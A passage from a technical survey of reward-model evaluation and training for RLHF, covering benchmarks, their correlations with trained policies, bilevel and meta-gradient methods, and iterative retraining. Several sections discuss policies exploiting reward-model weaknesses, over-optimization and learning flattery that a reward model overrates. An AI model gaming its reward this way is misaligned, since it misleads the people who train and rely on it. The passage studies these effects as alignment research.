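The tests in those experiments were automatic, but Frick and colleagues had people vote on the trained policies. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes 16,038 pairs of answers with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. It also includes answers that a program can check for correctness.

"How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF" used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, put the copies on Chatbot Arena, and collected 12,190 votes over six days. The training used DPO rather than policy gradient. For each of 8,000 prompts, Llama wrote 16 answers. The reward model's top choice became the preferred answer, and a randomly chosen answer became the rejected one. Only the order of the scores mattered, so in this respect the experiment is closer to best-of-16 than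 to PPO.

Simple pairwise accuracy on the human votes tracked the policies' ratings best. Other measures did worse:

- **Ranking whole language models.** Frick and colleagues used each reward model to rank 20 language models and compared the result with the voters' ranking. This agreement, measured by Spearman and Kendall correlations, had almost no relationship with the quality of the trained policies. A reward model can know which language models are better on average without being able to tell which of two answers is better.
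- **Checkable answers.** Accuracy on these, averaged over five areas, also tracked the votes, but less closely. Maths was the most informative single area.
- **The original RewardBench.** Its scores correlated negatively with the votes.

Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the votes. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they scored each reward model on its weaker categories of prompts instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

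The differences between the policies were small. The best had a rating of 1216 and the worst 1172, so users would prefer the best one's answer over the worst one's about 56% of the time. Each rating had a margin of error of about 10 points. Four of the nine policies were rated slightly below the original Llama model (1178), though within that margin. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, trained the lowest-rated policy, while one with 8 billion parameters trained the second best.

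These results are also evidence against a general rule that the reward model and the policy must come from the same family. InternLM2-7B, a reward model from a different developer than the policy, trained the third-best policy, with a rating of 1204. But DPO doesn't use the size of the gaps between scores or apply the reward model to new answers during training, so a mismatch may do less harm in DPO than in PPO.

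### Matching the benchmark to the task

A general benchmark may fail to predict which reward model trains the better policy because it tests the wrong skills. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark of reward models' knowledge of ten cultures, including their values and idioms. It has 8,576 prompts in ten languages, each with one appropriate answer and three worse ones.

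One study trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with GRPO against 17 reward models and tested the resulting policies on three multilingual question sets about culture and regional knowledge. Reward models' scores on the CARB benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results. Scores on M-RewardBench, a translated version of RewardBench that tests general skills, explained less than 10%. These percentages are squared Pearson correlations (r²), so the correlations were above 0.77 and below 0.32. Best-of-16 sampling with 20 reward models gave a similar contrast.

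Part of CARB's advantage may arise because GPT-4o helped write and translate the benchmark's prompts and also graded the policies' answers on two of the three tests. If GPT-4o is biased about which answers are culturally appropriate, that would raise the correlation. Still, the result shows that a benchmark score can predict the outcome of policy gradient training across reward models built on different language models.

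The source of the prompts also matters. Frick and colleagues took 7,000 of their 8,000 training prompts from the same Chatbot Arena data as their benchmark, and the voters came from the same website, which gave their benchmark an advantage over RewardBench. In a direct comparison, Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted policy quality much less well than accuracy on the prompts used to train the policy.

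Switching from one general benchmark to another is unlikely to improve predictions of policy quality. For the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used with PPO, scores on RewardBench 2, the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations correlated with one another at 0.89 to 0.98. The three Llama-based reward models that trained poor policies scored high on all of them.

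### Choosing the test answers

Even when a benchmark uses the right prompts, a reward model can score well without judging correctness. In the maths part of RewardBench, people wrote the correct solutions, while a version of GPT-4 without RLHF wrote the incorrect ones. The human solutions average about 219 tokens and often skip steps, and the incorrect ones tend to be longer, so a reward model can do well by preferring short answers.

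Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested 16 benchmark designs on 14 reward models for maths. They first measured how much each reward model lost in best-of-N sampling, for N up to 1,024. Let f be the curve of answer quality when the true reward chooses the answer, and g the curve when the reward model chooses it. Both are functions of d, the square root of the KL divergence, and start at zero. Their measure is the area between the curves divided by the area under f:

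$$\gamma = \frac{\int |f(d)-g(d)|\,\mathrm{d}d}{\int f(d)\,\mathrm{d}d}$$

A perfect reward model has a γ of 0. Kim and colleagues call γ the degree of over-optimization, but it includes any shortfall from a perfect reward model. For example, a reward model that chose answers at random would have a γ of 1, even though the answers it chose would not get worse as N increased.

Measuring γ for one reward model requires scoring more than 500,000 answers, so they looked for a small benchmark that could predict it. These are some of their results for one of the two policies, a maths model based on Mistral-7B, with correctness as the true reward:

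| Correct answer | Incorrect answers | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One from GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o answer in different styles | 0.21 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
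| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The most useful benchmarks had correct and incorrect answers that looked alike, and took the incorrect ones from many models. Three different mistakes helped much more than three rewordings of the same mistake. An earlier paper by members of the same group, *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, found that comparing one correct solution with many incorrect ones predicted the results of optimized policies better than RewardBench did.

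Policies also tended to be better when γ was lower, with an r² above 0.7 for PPO. The relationship was strong for best-of-64 too, but on one of the two test sets this was almost guaranteed, because Kim and colleagues had calculated γ from best-of-N results on the same problems. The PPO results are therefore stronger evidence. Accuracy on the better benchmarks also correlated more strongly with best-of-64 results than with PPO results.

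Kim and colleagues warn against designing a benchmark only to predict γ. The design that best predicted PPO results had an r² of 0.83 with those results, while another that predicted γ very well reached only 0.74. They compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But with only 14 reward models, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

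In a smaller test of nine reward models using best-of-16 sampling, their design also worked better than RewardBench and RM-Bench for coding. For safety, its Spearman correlation with the results was above 0.6, but its r² wasn't statistically significant.

### Discounting harmless errors

Another approach keeps the test answers and changes how errors count. In policy gradient, an answer that scores below the policy's average usually becomes less likely, so overrating it slightly may do no harm. Shang and colleagues use this idea, which comes from their categories of reward error, to define harm-aware accuracy. A reward model r gets an item right if

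$$\max_k\; r(x,y_k^-) \;<\; \max\left\{\,r(x,y^+),\; \bar V(x)\right\}$$

Here y⁺ is the best answer, each y⁻ is a worse answer, and V̄(x) is the average score of the starting policy's answers to the same prompt. Ordinary accuracy is the same formula without V̄(x).

Suppose the policy's answers average 5 points, and the reward model gives the better of two test answers 3 points and the worse one 4. This is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because training should make both answers less likely. If the worse answer scored 6, it would be an error under both measures.

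To test the measure, Shang and colleagues used RLOO to train four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with each of 13 public reward models. They ran each combination three times and treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated more highly with the improvement in true reward than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also tended to lose less of the possible improvement than choosing by ordinary accuracy. The pattern was similar with other prompts, with a different reward model supplying the true reward, and with a GPT model as the judge.

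But the correlations were still below 0.4, and some were negative. Shang and colleagues also tried giving less weight to items whose answers the policy was unlikely to write, but this didn't help consistently. They point out that any measure based on rankings gives limited information about the true reward, because a ranking doesn't show how much better one answer is than another.

The four-answer example from the start illustrates this limit. Reward model A swaps the answers worth 10 and 4, while reward model B puts the best answer first and reverses the other three. If the policy writes each answer equally often, the average score is 1.5 under both. On pairs, harm-aware accuracy removes one of B's three errors, raising B's score from three to four out of six. A's only error still counts, so A still scores higher, at five out of six, although B trains the better policy.

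The measure also has a loophole, because it counts an item as correct if all the worse answers score below the policy's average. A reward model that preferred anything the policy wrote to anything in the test set would get a perfect score, even if it ranked the test answers backwards. If the best answer also scores below the average, the policy may never learn to write it.

### Why the correlations differ

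The correlation between benchmark scores and policy quality depends on how much the reward models differ. Suppose it is 0.8 across all reward models. In a group whose benchmark scores vary only a quarter as much, it would be about 0.32, even if the underlying relationship were the same. This is called range restriction, and the narrow range of accuracies in *R-Align* is an example. Range restriction probably also contributed to the negative result for RewardBench in the experiment by Frick and colleagues, who chose reward models for their high RewardBench scores.

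The individual results of Malik and colleagues show how much the choice of reward models matters. They give these Pearson correlations with RewardBench 2 scores:

| Reward models included | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 14, without those trained on flipped labels | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| 12 with the same family and prompts as the policy | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 9 of those 12, without flipped labels | 0.71 | −0.26 |

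Removing three deliberately bad reward models changes the correlation between benchmark scores and PPO results from strongly positive to strongly negative. The negative correlation comes mostly from the Llama-based reward models, which have the highest benchmark scores but poor PPO results. The nine comparable reward models have PPO results within 1.2 points of one another, so the correlation of −0.26 among them probably reflects chance more than any harm from accuracy.

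Range restriction can't explain the difference between the two columns, because both use the same reward models and benchmark scores. Unlike best-of-16, PPO depends on how the reward model spaces its scores and how it scores answers that the starting policy would rarely write. PPO training can also end at nearly the same point with different reward models, as it did for these nine. Wen and colleagues also found a weaker relationship for PPO than for best-of-N in their gold-model experiment.

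Finally, most of these studies include few reward models. With nine reward models, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many combinations of measures and prompt categories, and the highest of many noisy correlations tends to be too high. More votes would make each policy's rating more precise but wouldn't increase the number of reward models.

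The problem is more serious in *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026), which tests whether reward models can recognize answers that suit a particular user. Ma and colleagues compared benchmark scores with policy quality for only six reward models and found Spearman correlations of 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. They conclude that their benchmark is "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. But if six reward models were ranked at random, the correlation would be at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. They base their claim of statistical robustness on the roughly 1,000 pairs per subject area, which make the estimate of each reward model's accuracy precise but don't make up for the small number of reward models.

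### Whether accuracy is necessary or sufficient

High benchmark accuracy doesn't guarantee a good policy. The Llama-based reward models had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of the 17 and selected answers well, but PPO against them barely improved the policy.

Malik and colleagues' results suggest that a reward model that mostly prefers bad answers is unlikely to work, but not that a good benchmark score is a prerequisite for successful RLHF, as they claim. The reward models that scored 6.1 and 22.1 trained policies that were worse than or about the same as the starting policy. But the one that scored 41.4 still raised the policy's average by 2.3 points, and one that scored 49.8 did as well as those in the high sixties. In theory, even a very inaccurate reward model can train a good policy if it gives a good answer the top score, but there was no such case in these experiments.

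Some accuracy therefore seems necessary in practice, but beyond that minimum a higher score on a general benchmark predicts little about the result of policy gradient training. The minimum probably differs between tasks, and no study has measured it for more than a few policies. A benchmark is most useful for ruling out bad reward models and for choosing one for best-of-N. For PPO, Malik and colleagues recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a language model from the policy's own family, instead of using the high-scoring model itself.

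## Training the reward model through the policy

Benchmarks help developers choose among finished reward models. Developers could instead adjust a reward model's parameters based on the answers given by the policy trained with it. This would apply decision-focused learning to RLHF, and researchers have tried several versions, mostly on small problems.

### Two levels of optimization

Write φ for the reward model's parameters and θ for the policy's. The inner level is ordinary policy training. It looks for the policy with the highest J, the average score minus the KL penalty:

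$$\theta^*(\varphi) = \arg\max_\theta\; J(\theta,\varphi)$$

The outer level chooses φ by judging the answers of the resulting policy:

$$\max_\varphi\; G(\varphi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta^*(\varphi)}}\left[U(y)\right]$$

U(y) could be 1 if people prefer answer y to a fixed reference answer and 0 if they don't. This is bilevel optimization, in which an inner optimization determines how good the outer parameters are.

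Finding the gradient of G takes three steps. First, φ affects G only by changing how often the policy gives each answer, so the score-function formula from operations research applies:

$$\nabla_\varphi G = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta^*(\varphi)}}\left[U(y)\,\nabla_\varphi \log \pi_{\theta^*(\varphi)}(y)\right]$$

Second, the chain rule splits the last factor into the effect of φ on the policy's parameters and the effect of those parameters on the answer's probability:

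$$\nabla_\varphi \log \pi_{\theta^*(\varphi)}(y) = \left(\frac{d\theta^*}{d\varphi}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

Third, implicit differentiation supplies the effect of φ on the policy's parameters. The slope of J with respect to θ is zero at the end of training, and it is zero again if φ changes slightly and the policy adapts. Therefore

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\varphi} = -\left[\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} J\right]^{-1}\nabla^2_{\theta\varphi} J$$

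The right-hand factor is the change in the policy's training gradient when the reward model changes. Multiplying it by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to θ, gives how far the policy moves before the gradient is zero again.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the true reward of the first is one point higher, and the starting policy gives each half the time. The reward model has one parameter, φ, which is how much higher it scores the first answer. The policy has one parameter, θ, which is the log odds of giving the first answer. If beta is 1 and p is the probability of the first answer, the slope of J in θ is p(1 − p)(φ − θ), so training ends at θ = φ. There, the second derivative of J in θ is −p(1 − p) and the mixed derivative in θ and φ is p(1 − p), which gives dθ*/dφ = 1. Raising φ from 0 to 0.1 therefore raises the first answer's probability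 from 50% to about 52.5%. If U is the true reward, the slope of G at φ = 0 is 0.25.

In this example, G keeps rising as the gap widens because the outer level has no KL penalty. With the same penalty at both levels, the best gap is the true gap.

A policy with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries. Developers can avoid writing out the full matrix, but they still have to estimate its effect from sampled answers.

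### Predictable comparisons and good answers

*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gave an early bilevel formulation of RLHF. It starts from iterative RLHF, in which developers train a policy, collect comparisons of its behaviour, refit the reward model and repeat. Each refit treats the comparisons as a fixed dataset, although a different reward model would have led to different behaviour to compare. *PARL* adds a term for this dependence to the reward model's gradient. It approximates the inner problem, policy optimisation, with a limited number of policy gradient steps. The paper proves that the average squared outer gradient shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of updates, assuming exact derivatives and a well-behaved inner problem with a single optimum.

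The experiments used simulated robots that learned to walk, open a door or press a button. A program compared pairs of behaviours using the true reward, with some deliberate mistakes and short-sightedness to imitate people. The baselines were PEBBLE and a variant, PEBBLE+SURF, which also retrain the reward model on new behaviour but leave out the extra term. Over five random seeds, the new method came close to matching training on the true reward, and it used up to 63% fewer samples than the baselines.

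The general formulation allows any outer objective, but for RLHF Chakraborty and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of the policy's own behaviours. That loss measures how predictable the comparisons are, and comparisons can be predictable even when the behaviour is bad. If a policy's answers are all equal in quality, comparisons between them can't be predicted better than chance, however good the answers are.

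Suppose one of two answers is four points better, the starting policy gives both equally often, and beta is 1. A reward model with the correct gap of 4 trains a policy that gives the better answer 98% of the time. Most pairs from this policy contain the same answer twice, so the average loss is 0.67. With a gap of only 1.2, the policy gives the better answer 77% of the time, and the loss falls to 0.55, the lowest for any gap. Exact bilevel training would therefore produce the smaller gap and the worse policy. Ordinary refitting, which ignores the effect of φ on the data, would recover the correct gap.

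This tendency is also visible in a version without an inner level. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) substitutes the exact KL-penalized solution for the trained policy, so the policy's implicit reward replaces the reward model, as in DPO. If L is the preference loss on K sampled answers, the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta L + L\sum_{i=1}^{K}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i)\right]$$

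Online DPO uses the first term. The second term makes answers less likely if their comparisons are hard to predict. The formula needs no inverse Hessian, but its outer objective still isn't policy quality. Comparing the policy's answers with those of a fixed reference policy would come closer to measuring it.

### Replacing the Hessian with a second policy

Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, avoid second derivatives by training two policies. One maximizes J, as usual. The other maximizes J + wG, where w is a small number, so it gives up a little of the reward model's score for a better outer result. If U doesn't depend on φ, the outer gradient is approximately

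$$\nabla_\varphi G \approx \frac{1}{w}\left(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}\left[\nabla_\varphi r_\varphi(y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\nabla_\varphi r_\varphi(y)\right]\right)$$

where π* is the first policy and π_w the second. The update raises the scores of answers that the second policy gives more often than the first, and lowers the others. This is called a penalty method because its derivation allows policies that fall short of the highest J but penalizes the shortfall with weight 1/w.

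In the example with a true gap of one point, suppose φ is 0 and w is 0.1. The first policy gives the better answer 50% of the time and the second 52.5% of the time. Dividing the difference by 0.1 gives 0.25, the same slope that implicit differentiation gives. Gupta and Huang's finite-difference losses for routes also compare two decisions in this way.

However, dividing by a small w magnifies sampling noise. With 100 answers from each policy, the estimate of 0.25 has a standard deviation of about 0.7. A larger w reduces the noise but makes the approximation less accurate.

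Earlier penalty methods for reinforcement learning typically retrained the policies almost to convergence before each change to the reward. Zeng and colleagues update the policies and the reward model together, taking larger steps for the policies. They also add a bonus for varied behaviour that fades over time, and prove that the method approaches a point where small changes to the reward no longer help. The proven rate is slow, since cutting the bound on the squared gradient to a tenth takes about ten billion times as many steps, or a thousand times as many if the bonus stays fixed. Actual training may converge much faster than these bounds guarantee.

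Zeng and colleagues also tested the method on a language model that learned to write happy tweets. Both the policy and the reward model were transformers with only four layers, and a rule-based program labelled the more positive of two texts as preferred. The new method reached higher sentiment scores than alternating updates without the extra term, standard RLHF, or a finite-difference estimate of the gradient. The paper shows these results as learning curves and doesn't state the size of the gain. Sentiment was the only measure, so a policy could score well by stringing together cheerful words.

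### Looking one update ahead

A cheaper approximation replaces the full inner training run with a single update. If the policy takes one gradient step of size α, its new parameters are

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\varphi), \qquad \frac{d\theta_{\text{new}}}{d\varphi} = \alpha\,\nabla^2_{\theta\varphi} J$$

The gradient no longer includes an inverse Hessian because the policy does not have to reach an optimum. Researchers call it a meta-gradient because it passes through a step of gradient-based learning.

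Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, uses a meta-gradient to derive a measure of how informative a reward is for a particular learner. For a single prompt, a tabular policy and no KL penalty, the measure is proportional to

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\left(r^*(y)-\bar r^*\right)\left(r(y)-\bar r\right)$$

where the bars mark averages under the current policy. The sum is high if the likely answers with above-average true reward also get above-average scores. Multiplied by α, it approximates the true reward gained in the next step.

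In the four-answer example from the start, where the policy gives each answer equally often, reward model A gets 0.41, reward model B gets 0.53 and a perfect ranking gets 0.78. The measure therefore correctly ranks B above A, despite B's lower ranking accuracy. However, A's value is also positive. A first step on A's scores improves the policy, but full training at a beta of 0.5 leaves it slightly worse than it was at the start. The measure can't detect this over-optimization because it covers only one update.

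Devidze tested the measure on two navigation tasks, one in a small grid with four rooms and one on a line where the agent must fetch a key before going to the goal. The policy was a table of action probabilities. Across 40 runs, agents learned faster with rewards redesigned for their current policy than with the original reward or rewards from an earlier method that did not adapt to the learner. The advantage was larger for a group of learners that started with different flawed policies.

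In these experiments, the designer knew the true reward and an optimal policy, neither of which is available in RLHF. The designer could only choose rewards that kept this policy optimal, so the redesign could speed up learning but couldn't correct a mistaken goal.

### Searching over a few weights

Developers can also treat the whole training run as a black box by trying different reward settings and keeping the one with the best result. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, did this with full-size policy networks but only a few reward weights. Their reward model gives one score per answer, which PPO normally receives at the last token. They spread part of that score over the earlier tokens, using either the reward model's attention or SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate each token's contribution to the score. The search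 sets the weight of each of these signals. The weights add up to 1, so the total reward for an answer stays the same.

Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next weights to try. Koo and colleagues ran 25 trials, each with PPO training on 80 samples, before a full training run. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained policies' answers with those of the starting policy. These are some of the win rates, adjusted for length:

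| Reward signal | 7B policy, helpfulness data | 3B policy, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Whole score at the last token | 48.7% | 57.6% |
| Attention, fixed weights | 51.4% | 61.4% |
| SHAP, fixed weights | 54.0% | 53.8% |
| LIME, fixed weights | 54.4% | 59.2% |
| SHAP and LIME, searched weights | 56.3% | 64.8% |
| SHAP and attention, searched weights | 56.9% | 51.1% |
| All three, searched weights | 51.0% | 59.6% |

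SHAP and LIME together beat the ordinary reward by about seven points on both datasets. Other combinations were less reliable, and SHAP with attention fell below the ordinary reward on UltraFeedback. All three signals together did worse than SHAP and LIME, although the search could have matched that pair by setting the weight on attention to zero. Koo and colleagues suggest that 25 trials were too few to tune that many weights.

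The outer level is also unsuited to correcting a reward model, because each trial was scored by the average reward that the same model gave to validation answers. If the reward model overrated flattery, the search would favour weights that helped the policy learn flattery faster.

### Policies that change their own reward model

In iterative RLHF, the policy also influences the reward model, because developers retrain the reward model on the policy's answers. The policy therefore affects its own future scores. To account for this, *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) reverses the two levels of PARL, making the policy the outer level and the retrained reward model the inner level.

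The policy's full gradient then has two parts. One is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The other, called the steering term, accounts for the effect of the policy's answers on the retrained reward model. Together they amount to ordinary training on the effective reward

$$\tilde r(y) = r(y) + \bar g^{\top} I(y)$$

I(y) is how the reward model's parameters would change if retraining gave answer y slightly more weight. The vector ḡ is the gradient of the scores, averaged over the policy's answers. Their product is the resulting change in the policy's average score. An overrated answer usually gets a negative steering term, because people's judgements of it will lower the scores.

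Ordinary iterative RLHF leaves this term out. The policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, retraining corrects their scores, and the policy then moves to other answers that the new reward model overrates. This process can fail to reach good answers, which Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse.

Suppose short, medium and long answers are truly worth 1, 2 and 0 points. People rate answers in points, but the reward model can only fit a straight line relating length to score. If half the policy's answers are short and half are medium, the line gives long answers a score of 3, and the policy starts writing long ones. If half its answers are then medium and half long, the refitted line gives short answers a score of 4. A straight line never gives medium answers the highest score, so the policy never settles on them.

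With the steering term, it would, because the term for a long answer in the first round is −3, which lowers the effective reward from 3 to the true value of 0. This works whenever the reward model minimizes squared error and includes an adjustable constant. After retraining, its errors on the policy's answers average zero, so their average score equals their average true reward. A policy optimized for its score after retraining therefore maximizes the true reward, even if the reward model can't represent that reward. When the reward model is trained on comparisons instead of ratings, the constant cancels and this argument no longer holds exactly.

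The exact steering term requires another inverse Hessian, so Gauthier and colleagues use a simpler correction, which they add to the score with an adjustable weight:

$$-\left(r(y)-r^*(y)\right)\left\lVert\nabla_\varphi r(y)\right\rVert^2$$

The correction lowers the scores of overrated answers and raises those of underrated ones. It has more effect on answers whose scores would change a lot with retraining. Its formula contains the true reward, which is normally unknown, so a second version estimates the error from the last retraining step. This version treats an answer as still overrated if its score fell in that step. Each correction also has a version for comparisons.

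They tested the corrections on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with a smaller network, DeBERTa-v3-base, as the reward model. Training ran for 500 steps. At each step the policy wrote eight answers to a prompt and learned to imitate the one with the highest corrected score. Only the last layer of the reward model changed during retraining. A 9-billion-parameter model then compared the policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions:

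| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with the true reward, against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Estimated correction, against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first result overstates the practical benefit, because the correction used the true reward of all eight candidate answers, while ordinary training used it only to label the chosen one. The second comparison is fairer but less conclusive, because a difference that large in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time and the experiment used one random seed.

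Another weakness is the true reward, which was the average log-probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gave to an answer's tokens. A policy could score well by writing what the starting model would probably have written, so the correction may have worked much like a KL penalty. The win rates compare the trained policies only with one another, so they don't show whether any improved on the starting model.

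A simulation with a small neural network as the reward model gives clearer evidence about what causes collapse. With two layers of 32 units, ordinary iterative training stayed far from the best policy, and the correction with the true reward brought it close. Widening the layers to 256 units largely removed the problem without the correction. Keeping all past training data, instead of only the latest 50 samples, also brought ordinary training close to the best policy. This agrees with the operations research results, where a more flexible predictor with enough data often made decision-focused training unnecessary.

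### The costs of fitting a reward model to one policy

Unlike ordinary policy training, all the methods that aim at true quality need judgements of the current policy's answers. Each change to the policy makes the old judgements less relevant. A program that checks answers or a strong AI judge could supply new ones cheaply, but developers could then train the policy directly on those judgements. Bilevel training makes the most sense when developers can afford good judgements for a small sample of answers but not for all of them.

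The methods also need more computation than ordinary RLHF. Computing the exact outer gradient requires training a policy to completion for every update to the reward model. The approximations have drawbacks: looking one update ahead misses later over-optimization, the penalty method trains a second policy and produces noisy gradients, and black-box search can handle only a few weights. Developers could reduce the computation by first training a reward model for accuracy and then adjusting a small part of it through the policy.

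A reward model fitted to one policy may also mislead anyone who uses it for something else. The reward model in the earlier example has to score the bad answer 3 halfway between the equally good answers 1 and 2, so putting answer 1 far ahead trains a good policy but ranks answer 3 above answer 2. If another policy never writes answer 1 and initially gives the other two equally often, training it with a beta of 0.1 and score gaps of one point would make it give the bad answer more than 99.9% of the time. An auditor who read the scores as judgements of quality would also wrongly conclude that answer 2 is worse than answer 3.

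Reward models trained for accuracy already have part of this drawback, because they can also suit one policy better than another. Developers could keep a separate reward model trained for accuracy to use in audits. Averaging the outer objective over several policies would make the reward model easier to reuse but multiply the number of training runs.

None of these experiments trains a complete reward model through a policy of even a billion parameters, and there seems to be no published test at the scale of current language models. Koo and colleagues came closest to that scale with a 7-billion-parameter policy, but they tuned only a few weights. Gauthier and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter policy, but changed how the policy learned and kept an ordinary preference loss for the reward model.

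## Changing the data, weights or target of the reward model's loss

Bilevel methods differentiate through policy training, which is expensive. Developers can instead keep the ordinary training loop and change one part of it so that it resembles the decision-based loss. The cheaper methods each approximate one piece of that loss:

| What developers change | What it approximates |
|---|---|
| The answers in the training data | π_r(y), how often the trained policy gives an answer |
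| The range of quality those answers cover | e^(r(y)/β), the extra weight on high-scoring answers |
| The target that the scores should match | e(y), the distance between the score and the true reward |
| The policy's objective | The regret itself, with a worst case in place of the unknown true reward |

All of these changes have produced better policies than some baseline. It is harder to tell whether the new loss caused the improvement, because most of the methods also give the reward model information that the baseline didn't have.

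### Fresh answers without fresh labels

A reward model usually learns from a fixed set of answers, but the policy's own answers become less like that set as it trains. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model after every policy update. For each prompt, R2M takes the group of answers that the policy has just written and, without anyone labeling them, treats the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. It then applies the Bradley–Terry loss to that pair.

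R2M also gives the reward model the policy's hidden states as input. These are the numbers the policy computes internally as it processes an answer. A small attention module combines them with the reward model's representation. Only this module and the output layer change during training, so the updates add little computation.

This approach puts weight on the answers that matter but has no way to detect wrong scores. Suppose two answers are equally good and the reward model scores one a point higher. The decision-based loss would shrink that gap, but R2M's Bradley–Terry term uses it as a label and widens it. If the reward model overrates flattery and the policy has learned to exploit this, the flattering answer gets the highest score and becomes the preferred example.

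A second loss term is meant to keep scores apart late in training, when the policy's answers become similar. It standardizes the scores for a prompt, turns them into probabilities and lowers the entropy of those probabilities. This favours scores that put one answer far ahead of the others, but not a wider spread overall, because multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the standardized scores unchanged.

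Huang and colleagues trained three policies with RLOO. The dialogue columns below show length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic chat benchmark. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary of a Reddit post to the dataset's summary.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-3B, dialogue | Llama 3 8B, dialogue | Pythia-2.8B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 15.5% | 22.9% | 42.3% |
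| Frozen | 21.9% | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Trained further on labelled pairs, then frozen | 22.8% | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Output layer updated on new answers, no hidden states | 23.2% | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 24.8% | 34.5% | 81.6% |

R2M produced the best policy in every column. The row above it comes closest to changing only the data, and its policies scored 1.3 and 2.6 points higher than the frozen reward model's in dialogue but 8.4 points lower on summaries. Most of R2M's advantage therefore seems to depend on the hidden states. When Huang and colleagues replaced these with random noise, the Llama policy's win rate fell to 25.4%, below the result with the frozen reward model.

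The R2M experiments don't include a reward model that reads the hidden states but learns only from a fixed set of labelled pairs, which would show whether updating on the policy's latest answers matters. They also don't include a reward model that gets new human labels during training, which would show how much R2M loses by relying on its own judgments.

The reward model's ranking accuracy on 1,024 test pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and to 78.6% with the Llama policy. The experiment therefore doesn't show a conflict between accuracy and policy quality. R2M may simply be a way to make a reward model more accurate.

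A smaller experiment in *Chasing the Tail* uses real labels to test how the choice of answers in the training data affects the policy. Zhang and colleagues trained two Bradley–Terry reward models, each on about 5,000 pairs of answers to medical questions, with one pair per question, labelled by GPT-4.1. The starting policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, wrote the answers for one reward model, and a much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote them for the other. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained policies' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the base model. The policy won 26.8% of comparisons when its reward model was trained on the starting policy's answers and 22.4% when its reward model was trained on Gemini's.

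Both versions used the same number of labels, so this is fairly direct evidence that labels are more useful on answers the policy is likely to produce. Using both sets of pairs raised the win rate to 30.7%, but it required twice as many labels and did not improve results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with grading criteria from experts.

### Telling excellent answers apart

That result makes it harder to act on the high-reward-tail theory, in which errors among the highest-scored answers do the most damage. The starting policy rarely writes excellent answers, so examples of them have to come from stronger models. But a reward model trained on those examples may learn the stronger models' style instead of what makes an answer good.

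Zhang and colleagues try to avoid this by replacing the learned score with a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria weighted from 1 to 3. GPT-4.1 writes a rubric for each prompt. During policy training, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checks each answer against the rubric, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets.

GPT-4.1 refines the rubric by comparing two answers and adding or sharpening criteria that separate them. In one example, two answers correctly diagnose a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and both score 18 out of 20. Only one mentions that the patient needs an urgent scan. The refined rubric includes the scan, so that answer scores 25 out of 27 and the other scores 22. When the process is repeated, each round compares the two answers that score highest under the current rubric, so the criteria increasingly concern differences among the highest-scoring answers.

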